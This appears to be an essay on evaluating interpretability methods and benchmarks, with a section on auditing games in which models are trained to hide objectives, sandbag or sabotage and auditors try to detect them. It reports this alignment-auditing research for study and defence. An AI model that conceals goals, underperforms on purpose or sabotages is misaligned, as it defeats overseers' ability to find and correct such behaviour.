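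Developers of newer methods have since used InterpBench, which keeps them from choosing the ground truth. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduced CircuitLasso and tested it on 16 of the benchmark's networks. CircuitLasso averaged 0.44 false connections per network, against 0.54 for EAP-IG, but it missed 1.90 true ones, against 1.65, so it made more errors in total (2.34 against 2.19). Its developers argue that false connections are usually a bigger problem than missing ones, which favours their method. This may be true, but it shows that developers who don't control the benchmark can still choose which errors count most.

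### MIB: many authors and hidden test data

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has 23 authors from 12 institutions, including developers of several competing methods. The benchmark has two tracks. The first tests methods for finding circuits in four language models, from the small GPT-2 to Llama-3.1 8B. Its tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and IOI, in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben had lunch, and Ben handed the bill to" with "Anna". The second tests methods for finding the part of an activation that holds a specific quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition. It also includes RAVEL's questions about cities.

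Each task has public data for developing methods and a private test set. Developers upload the circuits or features they have found, and the benchmark's website scores them on the private set. For IOI, the private sentences contain names that do not appear in the public ones. A method that has merely adapted to the public examples should therefore lose some of its lead.

Since nobody knows the true circuits of the four models, MIB measures how well a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ works when the rest of the network $\mathcal{N}$ receives replaced activations:

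$$f(\mathcal{C})=\frac{m(\mathcal{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N})-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the output favours one answer over another, and $\varnothing$ stands for a network in which everything has been replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit favours the answer exactly as strongly as the full network does. Mueller and colleagues calculate $f$ for circuits that keep different shares $k$ of the network's connections and combine the results into two scores:

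$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1\lvert 1-f(\mathcal{C}_k)\rvert\,dk.$$

A good circuit has a high CPR and a low CMD. If $f$ is 1.5, the circuit exaggerates the network's preference by half, which raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.5 in CMD. CPR thus measures how well the circuit performs the task, while CMD measures how far its behavior is from the model's.

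### Who developed MIB's winners

Methods that MIB's own authors had helped develop led both of its tracks. In the first track, the best method on average was a version of EAP-IG that Michael Hanna and Yonatan Belinkov had helped develop. A second version, which Belinkov and two more of MIB's authors had helped develop, came close. In the second track, distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger had helped introduce, did best.

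The win for DAS is weak evidence for or against bias. Mueller and colleagues called it unsurprising, because DAS was the only method in the test that learned its features from examples with known answers. DAS is also trained to maximise the score that the benchmark uses. Even so, it did no better than chance at finding the carried 1 in Gemma-2, and every other method also failed.

The EAP-IG result is less certain. MIB also includes one network trained, as in InterpBench, to contain a known circuit for IOI. On this network, the version of EAP-IG that won the track had an AUC of 0.71, slightly below plain EAP's 0.73, while the other version had 0.81. One small network is not enough to overturn results from four language models, but it is the only model in MIB whose correct circuit is known.

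Scores for models without a known answer can also be misleading. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits found by ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a fourth method. They counted a circuit as better if it reproduced more of the full model's answers on new inputs. On four language-model tasks, a common score for how well a circuit preserves the model's output ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. Geng and colleagues attributed this partly to the replaced activations, which give the circuit inputs it would not normally receive. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 selected errors.

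However, Geng and colleagues also used replaced activations to decide which circuit was better, so their standard may have the same fault. Some of the disagreement is also expected because one measure compares probabilities and the other counts matching answers. Still, the team had no evident stake in any of the four methods, and its results suggest that independent testers need to check the scores as well as the methods.

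### A shared task on MIB

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB's private test sets. Four teams entered a total of ten methods. The table shows the three settings in which the two strongest circuit-finding entries both competed. Each cell gives CMD (lower is better), then CPR (higher is better).

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
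|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, MIB's winning version | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

The hybrid ensemble averages the results of four methods, three of them forms of EAP. It had the best CPR, and none of its developers had organised the competition. Improved edge selection did especially well on CMD. Its developers included two of the organisers, Dana Arad and Belinkov. They entered it in nine settings, including a multiple-choice test on Llama-3.1, where its CMD of 0.45 was much worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner, because the best method depended on which score was used.

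It would be safer if organisers did not compete, because someone on their side has to hold the hidden data, and hiding the data does not protect the test from people who can see them. The organisers' entry was not obviously favoured here, but readers have to trust that the organisers were careful.

Only one team entered the second track. It extended DAS with non-linear functions and improved on it considerably. On Llama-3.1, the average accuracy for a city's country rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warned that such flexible methods can find features that the language model does not contain. Private test examples would not expose this fault.

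Developers can also use MIB outside the competition, where they again choose what to report. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared a new method, JuntaLearner, with MAttr on the public test data. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits exaggerated the model's preferences. JuntaLearner did far better on CMD and also led on two scores that the paper added. Preferring CMD is reasonable for anyone who wants to explain a model, but a developer of MAttr could have reported a win from the same data.

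### Searching for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group looks for it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published such a game in 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then searched for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them succeeded.

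The searchers could not adjust their methods to the answer. The scoring also left the trained model's builders little room to influence the result, because a team either named the objective or did not. But the game tested teams, which used several tools. Inspecting SAE features helped to reveal the objective, though one game with four teams cannot show how much each tool contributed. The game also can't be repeated with the same people once they know the answer.

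The UK AI Security Institute separated the roles more strictly in a game about models that hide how capable they are (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team of three or four people trained five models, some of them harmless decoys with odd behaviour. A blue team of the same size had to find the models that were underperforming on purpose, and a referee enforced the rules and judged the answers. The teams first played a trial game to check that no information leaked between them.

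The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when it could also train the models. In the first phase it accused all three harmless models, an error that a game without these decoys would not have revealed. Afterwards, both groups tried further methods together, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues did not count this as strong evidence that the blue team could have won with them, because everyone knew the answers by then.

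Anthropic has continued to test its own audits. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an AI agent had identified three models trained to sabotage the company openly and had not flagged two harmless ones. Anthropic built the models and carried out the audit.

### AuditBench: one team for models, agent and tools

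Replacing human searchers with AI agents makes the game repeatable. One agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models. AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, into a model in four ways. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 chats with a model, uses whatever tool it has been given and makes ten guesses at the planted behaviour. Another language model decides whether any guess is right.

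Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, trained the models, wrote the agent and adapted the tools. The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, and in 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% with the three best tools. For each of these tools, a second language model writes many prompts and returns all the answers to the agent. The team that built the benchmark had added this step, and the same tools without it did no better than chat.

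Six of the authors had also helped develop Petri, a program that holds long test conversations with a model. When given Petri's results, the agent succeeded in only 30.9% of runs, worse than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues reported this plainly and explained that they had used Petri's standard instructions, which focus on a narrow range of scenarios.

The team tuned its tools on 12 of the 56 models. These 12 covered six behaviours, and all had the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. The published success rates for these behaviours include results from the 12 models. The main example of an SAE helping also used one of them, a model hostile to AI regulation. The agent found this hostility in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE, instead of 1.

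Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the two groups of models with the milder training, and made almost no difference on the other. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Other tools also did worse on those models, so the simplest explanation is that the stronger training hides behaviours better. But the team had tuned its tools only on models with the milder training, so part of the difference may come from fitting the tools to those models. Separate results for the 44 models not used in tuning would help to show how much.

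### An independent test, role by role

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that interpretability still lacks widely accepted evaluation standards and that developers optimise different methods for different goals. An independent test should therefore start from one question that all its methods claim to answer, such as which connections carry out a task. Its organisers could then divide the work as Kreutz and colleagues did in their plant study, and keep the answers hidden as DREAM did.

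| Role | Task | Must not see |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Make the testbeds and write down the answers | Any method's results |
| Checkers | Try to show that a testbed works differently from what its builders think | Any method's results |
| Operators | Tune and run the methods | Answers for the sealed testbeds |
| Answer keeper | Stores the answers and scores the outputs | Names of the methods |
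| Analyst | Turns the scores into a ranking | Names of the methods |
| Developers | Supply code, instructions and corrections | The other teams' sealed testbeds and all their answers |

Before anyone runs a method, the coordinators publish a plan that states the question, the rule for including methods, the main score and the smallest lead that will count as a difference. They also set how much tuning each method gets, what happens when a run fails and how the analyst will average the scores. The answer keeper publishes a digital fingerprint of the answer file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.

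**Builders.** Teams that developed none of the methods build the testbeds that decide the ranking. Each developer also contributes one testbed, which the coordinators use only to measure how much developers gain from building their own. Several neutral teams are needed because the way a testbed is trained can greatly affect the scores. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models in seven ways to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Interpretability tools still found the quirk much more easily in some of these models than in others, and no way of training consistently made quirks easiest to find across quirks and tools. Some testbeds should contain nothing to find, like the decoys in the sandbagging game.

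**Checkers.** Checkers would look for errors in a testbed before anyone tests a method on it. APD's developers had already published their results on the compressed-computation network when Bhagat and colleagues showed that it probably did not work as its builders had expected. If checkers found such an error, the coordinators would drop the testbed before anyone knew which method it would have helped.

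Each method is run by an operator who has no stake in it. All operators get the same number of hours and the same computing resources. They practise on open testbeds, where they can see the answers. They then fix all settings, or a written rule for choosing them, and run the method once on the sealed testbeds. Without the practice stage, a poor result might only mean that the operator was still learning the method.

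**Developers.** Developers can help as much as they like until the settings are fixed. They can write instructions, inspect the operator's practice runs and correct mistakes, as Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues invited the developers of gene-perturbation models to do. The coordinators publish all questions and replies so that a developer's advice cannot secretly include hints about a testbed. If a program crashes on a sealed testbed, its developers may repair it using only the error message. They can also run their own method on the sealed testbeds as a separate entry, which shows how well it performs when experts run it.

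**Analyst.** The analyst follows the plan, decides anything it doesn't cover and ranks the methods before learning their names. The coordinators also hide who built each testbed until the ranking is done, because an unusually high score on one developer's testbed could reveal which method is theirs.

### Measuring the own-testbed advantage

The own-testbed advantage is how much better methods score on their own developers' testbeds than on other testbeds, after adjusting for method quality and testbed difficulty. In this example, which uses invented numbers, three teams each developed a method (A, B or C) and built a testbed. Neutral operators ran every method on every testbed, and a perfect score is 1.

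| Method | Testbed by A's developers | Testbed by B's developers | Testbed by C's developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.90** | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.72 | **0.88** | 0.66 |
| C | 0.68 | 0.70 | **0.85** |

Each method wins by 0.18 or 0.19 on the testbed its own developers built. If each team published only its own column, readers would see three papers, each reporting a different winner by a wide margin.

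The bold scores on the diagonal average (0.90 + 0.88 + 0.85)/3 = 0.877, and the other six average 0.685. The own-testbed advantage is the difference, 0.19. On the testbeds built by others, A averages 0.675 and B and C each average 0.69, so the three methods are nearly tied.

This subtraction works even if some methods are better or some testbeds easier. Suppose the score of method $i$ on testbed $j$ is

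$$y_{ij}=\mu+m_i+t_j+\delta\,[i=j]+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a general level, $m_i$ is the quality of the method, $t_j$ is how easy the testbed is and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The bracket is 1 when the method's own developers built the testbed and 0 otherwise, so $\delta$ is the own-testbed advantage. With $n$ methods, every method and every testbed appears once on the diagonal and $n-1$ times off it. Both means therefore contain the same average quality $\bar m$ and the same average ease $\bar t$. Leaving out the noise,

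$$\underbrace{(\mu+\bar m+\bar t+\delta)}_{\text{diagonal mean}}-\underbrace{(\mu+\bar m+\bar t)}_{\text{off-diagonal mean}}=\delta.$$

For example, if method A were better by 0.06 on every benchmark, one of the three diagonal scores and two of the six others would rise by 0.06. Both means would rise by 0.02, and the difference would stay at 0.19. If the advantage developers have on their own benchmarks varies between them, the subtraction gives its average.

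The averages on other teams' testbeds are a slightly less fair way to rank the methods, because A is never scored on its own testbed and C is never scored on its own, which is the hardest of the three. Comparing two methods directly on the third team's testbed avoids this. On C's testbed, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.66. On B's, A and C both score 0.70, and on A's, B scores 0.72 and C scores 0.68. These comparisons are similar to the neutral ones that Buchka and colleagues found in later papers.

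### When the calculation misleads

The cancellation depends on the effects being additive, which they might not be if two developers share an assumption. Suppose A and B both assume that features are independent and build testbeds with independent features. A then does well on B's testbed for the same reason as on its own, which raises an off-diagonal score and hides part of the advantage. Scores near 1 can also hide it, because a method that already scores 0.97 on other testbeds cannot gain 0.19 on its own. Testbeds from neutral builders would help reveal a shared assumption.

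Three methods are also too few to rule out luck. There are only six ways to pair three methods with three testbeds. If developers gained nothing from their own testbeds, pairing each method with its developers' testbed would still give the highest mean about one time in six. With four methods there are 24 pairings, so the chance falls to about 4%, and with five it is below 1%. Such a test should therefore cover at least four methods from separate teams.

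Even if the figure of 0.19 were precise, it would combine the effects of optimistic bias, the developers' expertise, and a legitimate fit between a method and the kind of network it is meant for. Nießl and colleagues re-tested four methods on each other's study designs and could not separate these effects.

The proposed test could partly separate them. Comparing the operators' runs with the developers' own entries on the same sealed testbeds would give an estimate of the effect of expertise. Suppose the developers' entries score 0.06 higher than the operators' on other teams' testbeds but no higher on the developers' own testbeds. The advantage would then be 0.13 with expert users instead of 0.19, so about a third of the 0.19 came from the operators' lack of experience.

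A neutral team could check for a legitimate fit by building a new testbed from A's published description of what the method is for. If A leads by 0.18 there too, it is a good method for that purpose, and its developers only need to state the purpose clearly. If the lead shrinks to 0.03, most of the original lead depended on details of the developers' own testbed. This check cannot show whether they chose those details to favour A or arrived at them by accident, but users can expect a lead of about 0.03 either way.

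A test like this would still provide little evidence about models in ordinary use. As *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out for auditing games, it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours also helps find those that arise naturally.

### What it would cost and who could do it

For small networks, computing would cost less than the time of the people who build and check testbeds and learn to use other people's methods. Gupta and colleagues usually needed one to eight hours on a single graphics card to train a network. Testing five methods on ten testbeds, with three random seeds each, would take 150 runs.

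Testing methods that need a human investigator would take far more work. The blue team in the sandbagging game had 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours per model, not counting its preparation or the red team's work. At that rate, testing five methods on ten models would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work. One person could not run every test, because someone who has found a model's secret with one tool cannot search for it again with another.

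AI agents can start each run afresh. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each combination of 56 models and 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 runs. But agents can use tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs where a text completion tool was available, the agent never used it. A low score may therefore mean that the agent did not know how to use the tool, as can happen with an inexperienced human user.

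Neutral experts may be harder to find than funding. Garriga-Alonso helped create ACDC, InterpBench and SynthSAEBench. Heimersheim worked on ACDC, APD and the re-analysis of APD's network, and co-wrote *The Model Organism Lottery*. Marks helped develop p-annealing and its scores, SAEBench and AuditBench, and took part in both auditing games. Excluding every method developer from such a test would rule out many of the people who know most about the subject.

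But not every role needs an interpretability expert. A statistician from another field could analyse the scores, and a conference or public institute could hold the answers. A test needs experts mainly as builders, checkers and operators, and they need to be neutral only about the methods in that test, so someone who works on SAEs could run circuit-finding methods. Graduate students and people in mentoring programmes could also be operators, as Jai Bhagat and Sara Molas Medina were when they re-analysed the compressed-computation network, provided that their supervisors have no stake in the result.

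Testers would also need somewhere to publish. In 2026, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to re-test published results with stronger competing methods, other models and other scores, and welcomed negative findings. This gives testers an outlet but does not separate them from builders, because each team still chooses which paper to re-test and how. A workshop that already runs a shared task and a hidden test set could separate the roles in steps, starting with a rule that organisers do not compete.
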